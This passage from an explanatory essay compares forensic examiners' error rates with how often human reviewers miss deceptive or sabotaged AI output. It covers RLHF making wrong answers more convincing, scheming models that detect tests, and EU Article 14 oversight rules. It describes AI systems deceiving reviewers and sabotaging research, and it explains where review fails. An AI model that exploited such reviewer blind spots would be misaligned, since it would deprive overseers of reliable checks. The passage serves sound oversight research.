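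For example, suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers miss 10%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they miss 80%. They miss 90 of the 200, or 45%. Training then reduces each kind of error by the percentage that reviewers catch, leaving 10 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. At the same miss rates, reviewers now miss 65 of the remaining 90, or 72%.

In this example, the miss rate rises even though fewer errors get through, so a rising miss rate does not prove that training has made things worse overall. Training did make things worse overall in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where RLHF left the model's answers about as likely to be wrong as before but made the wrong ones more convincing.

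A company might keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training as a safeguard. This should help if reviewers have different weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that people share systematic biases. Wen and colleagues' results partly support this warning. One of their reward models was trained on data from users of a public website, not from the graders who later judged the answers, yet the graders' miss rate still rose sharply. Because passages in that experiment were truncated, it is unclear how large the effect would be under better training.

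*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* gives other reasons why reviewers may struggle. AI agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. Agents can also produce research so quickly that people have to rush their reviews, and the agents may eventually rely on arguments that nobody can follow. If such an argument is a formal proof, a kernel can still check it, but no similar checker exists for whether an experiment measured honesty.

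Combining many results can also cause overconfidence, even if each one is sound. Suppose a company thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies each halve the odds that it is. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, which would make the studies worthless, the probability is about 5%. Correlated reviewers cause the same kind of overconfidence.

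Bowkis and colleagues do not test their argument in an experiment, and their worst case depends on how much of the research people hand over to AI. They accept that many current errors are easy to catch, but think the danger lies in harder tasks, where there may be no safe chance to learn from a mistake. DNA testing eventually exposed some of the errors that forensic examiners had made by eye, whereas a company that wrongly clears a dangerous model may learn of its mistake only from the damage the model causes.

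### Test results that expire

Fingerprints have changed little since the FBI's first black-box study in 2011, so the study is still useful to laboratories. But a reviewer's error rate on AI output may become outdated as soon as the developer retrains the model, as happened with Wen and colleagues' graders.

The company may therefore replace its model before a test that needs 5,900 reviews is finished. It could combine results from several versions, but the average would be reassuring only if the newest version was no harder to judge than the earlier ones. It is more practical to run a short open test on every new version and compare the result with the last one. This couldn't establish that the error rate is low, but it could reveal a large increase.

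Planted deception may also differ from the real kind. A volunteer who touches a glass for a fingerprint test leaves a print in the same way as a burglar, though the print may be clearer. But a lie that a researcher tells a model to produce may be quite different from one that training has encouraged. The probe results of Wen and colleagues and of Cooney and colleagues point to this problem.

Real cases would make better test items. When a company discovers that a model has given a false report, it can keep the report and show it to reviewers who have not seen it. But these cases include only deceptions that somebody caught, so they leave out the hardest ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff. The model's own mistakes then become the test items, and the published solution is the ground truth. This tests whether reviewers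 notice errors that nobody planted, though it can't show whether a mistake was deceptive.

### Clearing an output is more like an exclusion

The very low error rates of fingerprint examiners are for identifications. A reviewer who flags an output as deceptive does something similar, by declaring that the evidence is strong enough to accuse. A reviewer who accepts an output is closer to an examiner who excludes a suspect. Forensic examiners make that kind of mistake much more often:

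| Test | False identifications (compare false alarms) | False exclusions (compare misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, 2011 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Fingerprints, 2025 | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Palm prints | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Bullets, FBI study | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Sabotaged AI research | 31% | 49% |

The last row shows Shenoy and colleagues' human auditors at one threshold, and a different threshold would change both figures. The comparison is also loose because forensic examiners can answer "inconclusive", while a reviewer at a busy company often has to accept or reject. Even so, the 0.1% is the wrong figure to cite as evidence of what trained people can detect, because examiners accept more false exclusions in return for fewer false identifications. A company would usually want the opposite balance when reviewing a model that might cause serious harm.

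Companies may also copy the laboratories' habit of checking identifications but not exclusions. A flagged output gets attention because somebody has to decide what to do about it, while an accepted output goes straight into use. A second review of flagged outputs can only correct false alarms, so to catch misses, the second reviewer has to check the outputs the first one accepted.

That is expensive when deception is rare. In the first section's example of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer accepted 8,940, including 30 of the 100 deceptive ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose misses were independent of the first's, would find 21 of the 30, or one for every 426 outputs reviewed. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the second would find only about ten, or one for every 850. Most companies could afford this only for a random sample or for decisions where a miss would do serious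 harm, such as whether to release a model.

### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal requirement for human oversight among the rules discussed here. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively, interpret their output correctly, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

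Article 14 sets no maximum error rate for overseers and does not require anyone to measure how often they are wrong. A company could train its staff about automation bias without learning whether they had become any better at resisting it. The Act deals separately with the accuracy of the AI system, but an accurate system does not ensure careful oversight.

The EU AI Act contains one provision that resembles forensic verification. An organisation using a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act does not require either person to be unaware of the other's conclusion. It also allows EU or national law to waive the two-person check for police, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, which can exempt some of the uses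 where a false identification could do most harm.

None of this applies yet. After amendments in 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates.

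Technical standards could still add a measured test. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company meets Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for instance whether staff have had training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how often they notice wrong outputs and correctly override them. The checklist is cheap, but a company could pass it even if its overseers catch almost no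 wrong outputs. The empirical test measures whether they catch them, but it takes money and expertise, and somebody has to decide whether to repeat it each time the system or the staff change.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with an empirical test, which would be used where the checklist gives no clear answer. But forensic laboratories had certified examiners, written procedures and accreditation for years before anyone measured their error rates, so a clear pass on a checklist is not a good reason to skip the test. A regulator could instead require empirical tests wherever a missed error would do serious harm, and leave the checklist for lower-risk systems. Even a short test could identify an overseer who misses a third of the wrong outputs.
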